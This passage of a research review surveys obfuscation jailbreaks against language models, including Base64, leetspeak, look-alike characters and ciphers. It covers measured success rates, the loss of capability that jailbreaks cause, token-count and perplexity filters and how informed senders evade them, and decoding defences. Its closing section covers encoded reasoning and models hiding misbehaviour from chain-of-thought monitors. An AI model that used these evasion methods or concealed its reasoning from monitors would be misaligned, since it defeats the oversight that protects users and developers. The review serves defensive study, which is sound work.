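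Wei and colleagues tested Base64 encoding on 32 harmful requests and sorted the replies by hand into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 3% of the requests in plain text and 34% in Base64. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3% of the Base64 requests and refused 6%. The other 91% of its replies were unclear, apparently because it couldn't read the encoding. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not solve the problem by themselves, since safety training has to cover every new kind of text a model learns to read. They also argued that a safeguard needs to be about as capable as the model it protects. They had no access to the companies' training data, so they had only indirect evidence that gaps in safety training explained the results.

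Mismatched generalisation helps an attacker only if the model understands the altered request well enough to answer it. Later tests, mostly on small open models, confirm that altering the text often makes refusals rarer. But the model has usually misunderstood the request and seldom gives harmful help.

### Four outcomes instead of two

*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown. Maddula took 300 harmful requests, 50 in each of six categories such as cybercrime and disinformation, and wrote each one in seven forms. Five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters answered every version once, for a total of 10,500 responses. Simple rules labelled blank replies and short refusals, and a large language model that could see the original request labelled the rest.

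Each response received one of four labels. Harmful compliance means the model understood the request and gave practical help, and a safe response means it understood but gave none. A comprehension failure means the model did not understand the request and, for example, answered a different question. The fourth label covers responses too garbled or incomplete to judge, which were at most 1.3% of responses for any form. The last column of the table leaves out Mistral 7B, which behaved very differently from the other four models.

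| Form of the request | Harmful compliance | Safe response | Comprehension failure | Harmful compliance without Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.9% | 76.9% | 0.3% | 5.8% |
| Emoji added | 20.3% | 79.6% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Invisible characters | 17.2% | 82.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Look-alikes | 16.9% | 76.3% | 6.3% | 6.4% |
| Digits for letters (leetspeak) | 2.4% | 60.4% | 36.5% | 0.9% |
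| Hybrid of several changes | 2.4% | 62.4% | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| Base64 in an encoded wrapper | 0.1% | 32.9% | 65.6% | 0.2% |

No alteration raised harmful compliance above its plain-text level across the five models. Emoji, invisible characters and look-alikes left the text mostly readable and lowered harmful compliance a little. The other three forms nearly eliminated it, but they left the models confused. Mistral 7B, for instance, said it had decoded a request about attacking a database and then gave a recipe for tomato sauce. Several of the altered forms also added emoji or a new question around the request, so the table doesn't show the effect of the changed characters alone.

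Because every request appears in all seven forms, Maddula could also compare how each model responded to the same request in different forms. The models gave 343 harmful answers to plain-text requests. For these cases, the next table shows how the same model responded to the same request in each altered form. The last column counts harmful answers to requests that had not produced one in plain text.

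| Form | Still harmful | Safe response | Comprehension failure | Unclear | Newly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji added | 278 | 65 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| Invisible characters | 240 | 102 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
| Look-alikes | 207 | 82 | 51 | 3 | 46 |
| Digits for letters | 26 | 67 | 242 | 8 | 10 |
| Hybrid | 32 | 65 | 235 | 11 | 4 |
| Encoded wrapper | 0 | 34 | 299 | 10 | 2 |

With the encoded wrapper, none of the 343 answers was still harmful, but only 34 became safe responses, while 299 were misunderstandings and 10 were unclear. A two-way score that records only whether an answer is harmful would count all 343 as successes. Over all 1,500 encoded requests, that score would rise from 77.1% to 99.9%, even though the share of safe responses fell from 76.9% to 32.9%.

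A two-way score can also overstate an attack's success. If it counts everything except a safe response as a successful attack, the encoded wrapper gets a success rate of 67.1%, although only two of the 1,500 answers were harmful.

The number of newly harmful answers is the closest thing here to a count of successful jailbreaks. Look-alikes produced the most, 46 out of 1,157 requests (4%). Some may be due to chance, since each model answered each version only once and its answers vary from run to run.

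Mistral 7B gave 85% of the harmful answers in the study. It complied with 91% of the plain-text requests, so there were few refusals that altering the text could overcome. It also accounts for 273 of the 343 cases in the paired comparison. Those figures therefore mostly describe how altered text confuses a permissive model.

The labels are also less certain for the hardest forms. A human annotator agreed with 93 of 100 randomly chosen labels, but confirmed only 19 of 29 comprehension failures on leetspeak, hybrid and encoded requests. Of the other ten, the annotator judged six safe, two harmful and two unclear. If the same share (2 of 29) of the 984 comprehension failures on encoded requests were harmful, there would be about 68 more harmful answers, though two cases are too few for a reliable estimate. Maddula also used compressed versions of the models, which may read altered text less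 well than the originals, and did not test frontier models or harmless requests.

### Refusing harmless requests too

A model may refuse an altered request because it recognises the harm or because it refuses anything that looks strange. Only harmless requests in the same form can separate the two. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, gave four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same subjects. They then calculated a harm gap

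Δ = r(harmful) − r(harmless),

where r is the share of requests the model refuses. A model that refuses only harmful requests has a gap of 1, and one that ignores the difference has a gap of 0.

| Model | Plain text: harmful / harmless refused | Gap | Look-alikes: harmful / harmless refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% / 10% | 0.82 | 99% / 99% | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% / 11% | 0.81 | 91% / 30% | 0.61 |
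| Tülu-3-8B | 95% / 16% | 0.79 | 93% / 48% | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 38% / 1% | 0.37 | 91% / 63% | 0.28 |

A test with only harmful requests would rank Llama as the safest model on look-alike text, although it refused harmless requests as often as harmful ones. Mistral would also appear much safer with look-alike text than without it. Failure to read the text can't explain most of this, because the four models decoded 88 to 98% of it in a separate check.

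The altered requests came in a template that described the text as encoded. Zhang and colleagues also tested the template with unaltered text and found that it caused the loss of the harm gap on two of the four models, while the altered characters caused it on a third. This may help explain why Mistral refused 91% of harmful look-alike requests in this test but complied with 59% of them in Maddula's, though the two tests also used different requests.

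The results also depend on which characters replace the originals. With bold mathematical letters, Llama refused 59% of harmful and 41% of harmless requests, while Qwen's gap between the two refusal rates was 0.77, nearly as large as in plain text. Mistral couldn't read these letters and refused every request, so its refusals don't show whether it would recognise harm in text it could read.

### Recognising a request without acting on it

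Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, found that models that give off-topic answers to obfuscated requests can often still read them. The study covers ten open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and 200 harmful requests rewritten in three ways: English with digits in place of letters, Arabic in Latin characters, and Hindi in Latin characters. On average, the models refused 98.0% of the requests in ordinary English. When digits replaced letters, they refused 47.8%, gave off-topic replies to 51.8% and answered 0.4% on topic.

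To test reading separately from refusal, Bin Safi showed each model a rewritten request with four possible meanings and measured which answer letter it gave the highest probability. The model wrote no reply, so it had no chance to refuse. The wrong options closely resembled the right one, and the right one appeared in each of the four positions in turn. Some models couldn't handle the question format even when the right option was an exact copy of the request, so their results don't count. In all 12 remaining combinations of model and rewriting, the rate at which models identified the meaning was 22.0 to 80.5 percentage points higher than the rate at which they answered or refused the request in normal use.

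Choosing among four meanings is easier than understanding a request unaided, so this test probably overstates how well the models read in practice. Still, it shows that much of the information was available to them. In 11 of 15 combinations, models refused more often when the prompt told them to decode the request first and then respond to the decoded version. This resembles the gains from writing out a noisy maths problem, and it required no retraining. A comprehension failure in Maddula's sense therefore describes a single response and does not prove that the model cannot read the text, since it may succeed with a different prompt.

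Specific harmful content was rare, appearing in at most 4.5% of responses for any combination of model and rewriting. Across all six written forms, only 116 of the 548 on-topic answers to harmful requests contained such content, and many of the others were general or cautionary.

### What obfuscation costs in capability

An attacker also needs a good answer, and many jailbreaks make a model less capable. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested 37 jailbreaks by giving harmful requests to a model without safety training and harmless exam questions to GPT-4o. Neither model had much reason to refuse, so a worse answer had to come from the jailbreak itself. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in other tests tended to lower answer quality the most.

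Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, named this loss and defined it as

tax = (B − J) / B,

where B is the accuracy of the model without safeguards and J the accuracy of the answers that a jailbreak obtains. They made models refuse harmless maths and biology questions, so that they could mark the jailbroken answers right or wrong. The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, depending on the attack.

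Obfuscation can make a model much less accurate by this measure. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. It normally scored 74.2%. Under two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the answer, it scored 32.3% and 49%, a tax of 56% and 34%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the first attack left the model little better than chance. Both attacks went well beyond changing a few characters. Cunningham and colleagues were more worried by the difference between the two scores than reassured by the drop, because the difference suggests that attackers can find methods that reduce accuracy less.

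*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later study by four Anthropic researchers, supports this. The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers or encodings, to harmless science questions and recorded the best score from ten ways of asking. The table shows accuracy without a jailbreak and average accuracy with one on three of their five tests. WMDP Bio mostly requires recall of facts, GPQA Diamond requires more reasoning, and CloningScenarios has long problems about laboratory procedures.

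| Model | WMDP Bio, normal / jailbroken | GPQA Diamond, normal / jailbroken | CloningScenarios, normal / jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 82.2% / 55.1% | 64.6% / 39.1% | 57.6% / 39.7% |
| Sonnet 4 | 85.5% / 73.8% | 70.2% / 51.4% | 63.6% / 44.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% / 77.8% | 74.2% / 56.6% | 66.7% / 48.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 88.5% / 82.4% | 83.3% / 68.5% | 75.8% / 62.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 88.7% / 83.5% | 85.9% / 70.9% | 75.8% / 62.7% |
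| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 89.9% / 87.8% | 92.4% / 87.3% | 97.0% / 73.2% |

Across all five tests, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could think at length. Most of Opus's loss came from CloningScenarios, where it lost about a quarter of its accuracy. Its average loss on the other four tests was about 3.5%.

### Does obfuscation defeat itself?

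These results support two readings. Obfuscation may be largely self-defeating, because text strange enough to avoid a refusal also confuses the model. Alternatively, this confusion may offer protection only until models get better at processing obfuscated text.

Obfuscating a request often leaves a small model unable to answer it usefully. In Maddula's and Bin Safi's tests, heavy alterations produced a lot of nonsense and little harmful help. But comparisons between weaker and stronger models mostly suggest that this protection weakens as models become more capable. GPT-4 could answer Base64 requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't read. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the stronger Claude models lost less performance on almost every jailbreak, and simple encodings such as Morse code and Base64 hardly affected them. An audit of transcripts from three of the models found that correct answers correlated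 strongly with successful decoding (0.79).

Nikolić and colleagues found no such trend. The jailbreak tax was roughly as high for the Llama model with 405 billion parameters as for those with 8 and 70 billion. The most likely reason is that few of their attacks used encodings. In the most damaging attacks, another language model rewrote the prompt, which can lose part of the question, whereas a cipher preserves the whole question for any model that can decode it.

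Some protection may last longer on extended tasks. Zhu and colleagues tested a version of Opus 4.6 on research tasks that involved many steps and tools, and nine jailbreaks lowered its score by 40% on average. The cipher attacks required the model to keep its work encoded throughout, so that a monitor could not simply read it. The model often reverted to plain text, so the experiment only roughly indicates what a determined attacker could achieve.

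A model that is better at reading obfuscated text also has a better chance of recognising a request it should refuse, so better reading does not necessarily help the attacker. When digits replaced letters in Bin Safi's harmful requests, the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 refused 32% of them and the 27-billion-parameter version refused 78%. Maddula also tested GPT-OSS 20B, which is larger than the five main models, but reported its results separately because its settings had varied. It misunderstood only 4% of the leetspeak requests and responded safely to 94%. Zhu and colleagues used harmless questions, so their tests cannot show whether stronger Claude models refuse more harmful requests.

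The evidence therefore better supports the second reading, though a model that is no longer confused may refuse rather than comply. Its response depends on how well safety training covers altered text and on the filters around the model. Most of the 28 jailbreaks did not get past Anthropic's current classifiers. One automated attack, which leaves the question unaltered, evaded them with almost no loss in the model's accuracy. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on lost capability in a safety case, which is a developer's argument that a system is safe enough to release. That advice seems right even though they tested only one company's models, because a developer who relied on confusion would have to measure it again for every new model and would probably find less of it each time.

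### How to judge a reported success rate

Researchers usually summarise a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which it works. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of these rates use numbers that measure different things. A rate means little unless the reader knows who or what graded the answers, what counted as success, how many attempts the attacker had, and whether the attacker could adapt to the defence.

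The choice of grader can completely change a jailbreak's measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 harmful requests into languages with little training text and sent them to three small models. The success rate was 96.0% when they counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success, 62.7% with a trained classifier, and 2.7% with a language model given detailed marking instructions. They also read the final replies from one model and found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English. The same problem occurs with altered characters. In Bin Safi's leetspeak test, counting replies without refusals would give a success rate of about 52%, although only 0.4% of the replies were on topic.

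The marking instructions came from Souly and colleagues, who score an answer as

score = (1 − r) × (s + c) / 2.

Here r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, while s and c measure how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 0 to 1. In a comparison of several graders with human ratings of 1,361 responses, the search for refusal phrases rated answers 0.48 too high on average on a scale from 0 to 1, and the paper's own method rated them 0.01 too high. A convincing answer can still be wrong, so tests with known correct answers, such as those behind the jailbreak tax, remain useful. The result also may not hold for a different language model that follows the same instructions.

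Extra attempts raise the rate even if the attack gets no better. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

If each jailbreak attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success reaches about 60% after 90 attempts. Similarly, a grader that wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful has a 63% chance of recording at least one false success in 100 harmless answers.

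A fair comparison gives the unaltered request as many attempts as the altered one. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 each of their 50 requests 100 times in plain wording. By the strictest of the three graders, it gave at least one harmful answer to half of the requests, compared with none when each was asked only once. An informal check by hand put the 100-attempt figure at about 42%. An obfuscation that succeeded on 50% of requests within 100 attempts would therefore have done no better than plain wording on this model.

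Low success rates can mislead too, especially if the test uses only familiar attacks. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 defences and found that their performance varied greatly with the style of attack. A BERT classifier caught 92% of harmful prompts from the collections it had trained on, but 75% of those from new collections. A real attacker can also switch methods after a failure. Base64 alone worked on about a third of the requests that Wei and colleagues sent to GPT-4, but for every request, at least one of their 28 attacks worked.

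The most informative tests let skilled people adapt to the defence over a long period. In one round of testing by Cunningham and colleagues, participants in a paid programme sent 569,000 queries to a model behind a two-stage classifier. None found a single method that got answers to all the target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. Experts outside the programme later found methods that worked on most questions, but this took automated tools and a great deal of effort.

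## Detecting that a text is encoded

A filter that can't decode a request may still be able to detect that it is encoded. Ordinary safety classifiers make little use of this clue. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested two open classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 100 harmful prompts in each of 19 altered forms. Neither classifier blocked more than 2 of the 100 prompts in any genuine cipher, and neither showed much sign of reacting to the encoding itself.

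Another kind of check measures how far a text departs from normal writing, without considering its meaning. It takes very little compute and is accurate on the encodings researchers have tried. But it also flags some ordinary text, which makes up nearly all real traffic.

### Counting characters per token

A cipher breaks up the common strings for which a BPE tokenizer has long tokens, so the same number of characters takes more tokens. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, turn this into a filter with four steps:

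1. Tokenize the text with a BPE tokenizer.
2. Divide the number of characters n by the number of tokens m, which gives c = n / m.
3. Flag the text as encoded if c is below a threshold T.
4. To find an encoded part of a longer text, repeat the calculation for every run of w neighbouring tokens, and flag any run that falls below T.

GPT-4o's tokenizer turns a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, for example, into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. A Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same number of places in the alphabet, keeps the length the same but raises the count to 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The filter's threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92 characters per token, so a passage of this length is flagged if it has at least 210 tokens. The filter passes the plain version and flags the cipher, and neither is close to the threshold.

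The fourth step matters because ordinary text raises the average number of characters per token. If the enciphered passage came after two plain passages of the same length, the whole text would average 3.3 and pass.

For their main test, Zychlinski and Kainan took 19,816 English prompts from seven public collections and wrote each one in five encodings: binary, Base64, a Caesar cipher, reversed text, and digits in place of letters. They then chose the best threshold for each of four tokenizers.

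| Tokenizer | Threshold | Accuracy on all texts | Accuracy on ordinary text and Base64 only | Ordinary prompts wrongly flagged (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8% | 99.6% | about 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% | 99.6% | about 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% | 99.8% | about 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% | 99.4% | about 1.2% |

The paper doesn't report the last column, but it can be inferred from the paper's other figures. For each tokenizer, accuracy was identical when ordinary prompts were compared with Base64, the Caesar cipher, binary or digits for letters. The simplest explanation is that the filter caught nearly all the texts in those four encodings and that all the errors were ordinary prompts it wrongly flagged. Half the texts in each comparison were ordinary, so an overall error of 0.4% would mean that the filter flagged about 0.8% of the ordinary prompts.

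The filter also worked on texts of only about three tokens, which makes the sliding window possible. But Zychlinski and Kainan demonstrate the window on a single mixed text, with runs of five tokens, and give no false positive rate for it (the share of ordinary texts it would wrongly flag). That rate could be high, because at Gemma's threshold the window flags any five tokens that contain 14 characters or fewer, and a few short words with punctuation can meet that condition. Suppose each window had a 0.5% chance of a false flag. A message of 500 tokens contains 100 non-overlapping windows, and if they were independent, the chance of at least one false flag would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39%. An operator would probably need a lower threshold for windows than for whole texts, or a rule that flags a text only when several neighbouring windows fall below the threshold.

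### Perplexity filtering

An older check uses perplexity, the measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. For tokens x₁, …, xₘ,

log PPL = −(1/m) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₘ | x₁, …, xₘ₋₁)],

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. The filter flags text above a chosen limit.

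Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a perplexity filter against strings of gibberish that an automated search had added to harmful prompts. The filter caught practically all of them. It also flagged an average of 6% of ordinary instructions, or 9% when it checked the text in windows of ten tokens.

The number of characters per token distinguishes encoded from ordinary text better than perplexity does. When Zychlinski and Kainan measured both with three small language models, the perplexities of ordinary and encoded prompts overlapped, and the two groups were clearly separated only after they added characters per token. They give plots but no error rates, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

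A likely reason for the overlap is that some encodings are easy to predict. Binary text consists of zeros and ones, so a tokenizer that groups digits in threes can produce only eight different full groups. A model that predicts this pattern could reach a perplexity of about eight without decoding anything. A plain sentence on an unusual subject, however, can have a high perplexity. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) lists technical documentation, multilingual text and specialist jargon among the harmless material that may score high.

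A perplexity limit also transfers badly from one collection of prompts to another. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used a limit that was supposed to keep false positives within 1%, but it flagged 26.75% of the 2,000 ordinary prompts and 28.67% of the jailbreak prompts. Seven of the ten kinds of jailbreak did not encode or translate the request, which explains the low catch rate but not the false positives. Characters-per-token thresholds could have the same problem, and nobody seems to have tested them on a new collection of prompts.

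Counting tokens also takes less compute than a perplexity filter, which has to run a language model over every prompt. A service already tokenizes its prompts, so counting adds only a division.

### When almost all traffic is ordinary

Five in six texts in Zychlinski and Kainan's test were encoded, so a filter that flagged everything would have scored 83%. More importantly, the test's mix of texts was unlike that of a real service, where ordinary texts outnumber encoded ones.

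As an illustration with invented numbers, take a million prompts, of which 100 are encoded, and a filter that catches all 100 and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. The filter raises about 5,000 false flags, so only 2% of its flags are right. Its accuracy is still 99.5%. (A filter that never flagged anything would score 99.99%.)

If π is the share of texts that are encoded, TPR the share of these that the filter catches, and FPR the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

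precision = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)).

The next table keeps the same filter and changes only π.

| Encoded texts per million | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 833,333 (as in the test) | 833 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 4,950 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 4,995 | 17% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 2% |

This problem is well known in computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in detecting intruders. A later version (Axelsson, 2000) compares the problem to a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) applies the formula above to language models that judge whether another model's answers have a hidden intention. One judge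 had a precision of 0.82 when half the answers had a hidden intention. By the formula, its precision would fall to about 0.19 if 5% did.

If 100 prompts per million are encoded, a detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.01% for half its flags to be correct. Measuring a rate that low takes far more than 19,816 ordinary prompts, because the detector would be expected to wrongly flag only two of them. As far as these studies show, nobody has published the share of encoded prompts on a large service, so each operator would have to estimate it from their own traffic.

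### Ordinary text with short tokens

The 0.5% in the example may also be too low for many services. Zychlinski and Kainan's ordinary prompts were all in English, on subjects such as a video game and ethical decisions, and none of the seven collections consisted of source code or logs.

Code is less of a problem than one might expect. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) ran ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text. Python code and essays had the most characters per token and emoji the fewest, and for most models the difference was nearly tenfold. Technical papers had noticeably fewer than essays. According to *TokAlign++* (2026), Llama 3's tokenizer averages 4.13 bytes per token on Python and 4.60 on English, but 2.78 on mathematical papers. Bytes and characters are equivalent in plain English text and nearly so in these papers, so the average paper is just above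 the Llama threshold of 2.71 characters per token, and many individual passages must fall below it.

Logs and configuration files are harder to distinguish from encoded text because they contain identifiers, access keys and long numbers. *CASHEWS* (2026), a paper on finding malicious software packages, notes that such random-looking strings contain few familiar patterns, so they take more tokens. If a tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, a column of figures has about one character per token, and the filter will flag it whatever the exact threshold.

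Developers also paste real Base64, since programs often use it to store images and certificates. A filter can correctly detect that this text is encoded even though the text is harmless. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes a safety classifier for AI agents, pairs its examples of risky encoded requests with harmless ones, such as a request to decode a Base64 greeting and a question about why web addresses write a space as %20. Even a perfect detector of encoding would therefore need a separate step to judge harm.

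Languages other than English cause far more false flags than code does. *Chinese Language Is Not More Efficient Than English in Vibe Coding* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites an informal count for GPT-4o's tokenizer of about 4.75 characters per token in English and 1.33 in Chinese. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers* (2026) found that most of OpenAI's tokenizers from GPT-2 onwards produce several times more tokens per character in Hindi, Japanese and Chinese than in English. Of the 142,808 real chatbot conversations in *ShareChat* (2025), 61.8% are in English and 18.0% in Japanese. If a service had the same mix and used the English threshold, Japanese alone could produce up to 180,000 false flags per million prompts, compared with the 5,000 in the example.

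Zychlinski and Kainan saw the same failure with Chinese and Arabic. Their remedy is to run a second tokenizer, the one from GPT-2, whose vocabulary is mostly English. GPT-2 has to break most Chinese characters into bytes, and a fragment of a character, decoded separately, still shows up as at least one placeholder symbol. They therefore decode each token tᵢ of a prompt p separately, add up the lengths, and compare the total with the length of the prompt:

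ρ = (len(t₁) + len(t₂) + … + len(tₘ)) / len(p).

ρ is exactly 1 for plain English, Base64 and the other four encodings, and at least 2 for a three-character Chinese question that takes six GPT-2 tokens. The filter applies the characters-per-token threshold only when ρ = 1.

The remedy ought to work for other scripts too. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) measured 1.7 bytes per token for GPT-2 on Hindi and 9.3 for Gemma 3. A Devanagari letter takes three bytes, so most of GPT-2's tokens for Hindi must be fragments of letters.

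But this only exempts such text from the check. Zychlinski and Kainan didn't test encoded Chinese or Arabic, because they saw too little evidence that such attacks succeed. A strict cut-off at 1 would also exempt an English message that contains a single emoji if GPT-2 splits the emoji into bytes. An operator should therefore calculate ρ for each stretch of a text instead of once for the whole prompt. A separate threshold for each language would cover more text, but requires reliable language detection. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of developers' conversations with coding agents, prompts that mixed code with English often confused the language detector.

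### Light misspellings and informed senders

The method rarely detects light misspelling. King's passage has 114 words and would need 82 more tokens to fall below the threshold. If each typo added two tokens, someone would have to misspell 41 words, more than a third of the passage. A sender who alters only a few key words will therefore go unnoticed. Zychlinski and Kainan's digit-for-letter substitution was easy to catch because it changed several common letters wherever they occurred. Checking a short window of text might catch one badly misspelled word, but it would also flag surnames, abbreviations and product codes. Normalisation and classifiers trained on altered text are better suited to light alterations.

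Senders can also adapt, because the tokenizers are public and anyone can calculate a text's score before sending it. The five encodings in the test were all fixed in advance by people who were not trying to stay above the threshold. A message written in fluent sentences or disguised as ordinary words keeps its long tokens. Perplexity filters have the same weakness. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), one flagged none of 3,000 fluently worded harmful prompts.

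Some evidence suggests that a filter hinders attackers even when they know about it. When Jain and colleagues made the automated search keep perplexity low as well, its success rate soon fell below that of plain harmful requests. But the later report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with a perplexity filter set to a 1% false positive rate, the best attack on Gemini 2.0 still worked more than 90% of the time. The same report shows that testing against a fixed set of attacks can make a defence look much stronger than it is. A set of planted instructions that had worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 worked only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, but new ones developed against Gemini 2.5 worked 94.6% of the time in one scenario.

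*Unread or Unenforced?* also cites an earlier proof that no filter much faster than the model it protects can separate all harmful prompts from harmless ones. A filter that only divides two numbers is about as fast as a filter can be, so nobody should expect it to stop a determined sender. It is still useful because it makes the standard encodings unusable with almost no computation, and strong models read Base64 and similar codes with little loss of ability.

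### What to do with a flagged text

The simplest response to a flagged message is to block it. In the example, this would block 5,000 ordinary messages to stop 100 encoded ones, some of which are also harmless. A company whose chatbot only answers questions about deliveries could lower the threshold, accept more misses and block the messages that are still flagged, since its customers have no reason to send Base64. A coding assistant that did this would refuse some of its normal work.

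A gentler response is to decode the text and check it again. DecipherGuard first tries to decode each prompt as Base64. If that fails, it runs a language detector and translates the prompt if it is in Zulu, a language that Llama Guard handles badly. Otherwise it tries the possible Caesar shifts until the detector classifies the result as English. It then passes the resulting text to a fine-tuned version of Llama Guard. DecipherGuard blocked 98.74% of harmful prompts encoded in Base64, compared with 2.55% for the original Llama Guard, and 84.91% of those in the Caesar cipher, compared with 4.84%. The false positive rate on ordinary prompts rose from 0.13% to 1.12%.

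Decoding accounted for only part of the improvement. Over all ten kinds of jailbreak, the original Llama Guard blocked 57.65%. Decoding alone raised this to 76.23%, fine-tuning alone to 92.31%, and both together to 94.05%. Three of the ten kinds were Base64, Caesar and Zulu. To reach 92.31% without decoding, the fine-tuned classifier must have blocked at least 74% of the prompts of these three kinds, even if it blocked every prompt of the other seven. It may have learned to read such text, or, because the fine-tuning used only harmful prompts, it may have learned only to treat such text as unsafe. Testing it on harmless Base64 would distinguish these explanations, but the only harmless prompts Yang and colleagues tested were in plain English. They also did not measure running time.

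A decoder with fixed rules handles only the encodings its rules cover, and those rules can damage ordinary text. Górski and colleagues, for example, had to protect numbers, web addresses and email addresses from their clean-up step, which turned digits back into letters.

A language model can decode more kinds of text, but it may lose information in the process. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model restate each request in plain language for a safety classifier. On average, five classifiers blocked 97.4% of harmful requests in plain words and 43.4% of the same requests written as computer code. After the model restated the code as prose, they blocked only 18 to 27%. Checking the undecoded text as well raised the rate for code to 36%.

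That second look reduced attacks more than any other step across the full set of eleven text and image encodings, but it also increased refusals of harmless requests with every classifier and model tested, to between 83 and 91% for the better-calibrated classifiers. The harmless requests were chosen because they resemble harmful ones, and the two models refused 26% and 60% of them with no classifier at all, so refusals in normal traffic would be much rarer. Decoding alone did not always increase refusals of harmless requests. For text requests, it lowered the share refused with WildGuard from 79% to 68%.

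In this design, the classifier checks a decoded restatement of the text, but the model still answers the original. Giving the model the decoded version instead would mean that both read the same text, but a developer who wants to know why a Base64 string is faulty needs the model to see the string.

The remaining option is to send flagged texts to a stronger, slower check, roughly as Jain and colleagues recommended for perplexity filters. In the example, this check would receive 5,100 prompts in a million. If it costs 100 times as much per prompt as the service's normal check, the total cost of checking rises by about half. Human reviewers would need 85 hours at one minute per prompt. Suppose the stronger check catches 90 of the 100 encoded prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the 5,000 ordinary ones. Of its 140 flags, 64% would be correct, compared with 2% of the original flags.

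Those figures assume that the second, stronger check can read the encoding. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard would let through nearly every enciphered prompt that the lightweight first filter sent them. The second check has to be a model that reads encoded text about as well as the model it protects, which is practical because it runs on only one prompt in 200.

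## Hidden messages and encoded reasoning in model output

In the cases so far, a person altered a text and a filter or a model had to read it. A model can also produce the obscured text itself. If it writes in a way that it can use but a monitor can't interpret, the monitor has the same problem as a classifier given a cipher. Training can produce such a code as a side effect, without anyone intending it.

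### Why monitors read a model's reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its steps before it answers or acts, and researchers call this text its chain of thought. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), one frontier model typically monitors another by reviewing both its actions and its chain of thought. A harmful plan may appear in the reasoning before the model carries it out. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that monitoring the chain of thought is promising but imperfect, and that developers' decisions could destroy it.

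A model's written reasoning is informative because the model often needs it. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only so many steps in sequence before it has to write something. For a longer calculation, it writes down intermediate results and reads them back. Research summarised in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that models struggle to evade monitors on tasks that require written reasoning. So if a harmful plan is too complicated to work out without writing, and the text contains no sign of such a plan, the model is probably not making one. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, point out that this argument essentially only has to rule out a model that does its harmful reasoning inside text that seems to be about something else.

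Even without concealment, a chain of thought is an unreliable record. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* found that correct answers often come with invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems. Training can make the record less reliable. In earlier work that the paper summarises, models penalised for bad reasoning kept cheating while writing harmless-looking text, and models trained only on documents describing a monitor learned to leave their misbehaviour out of the chain of thought.

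### Three separate abilities

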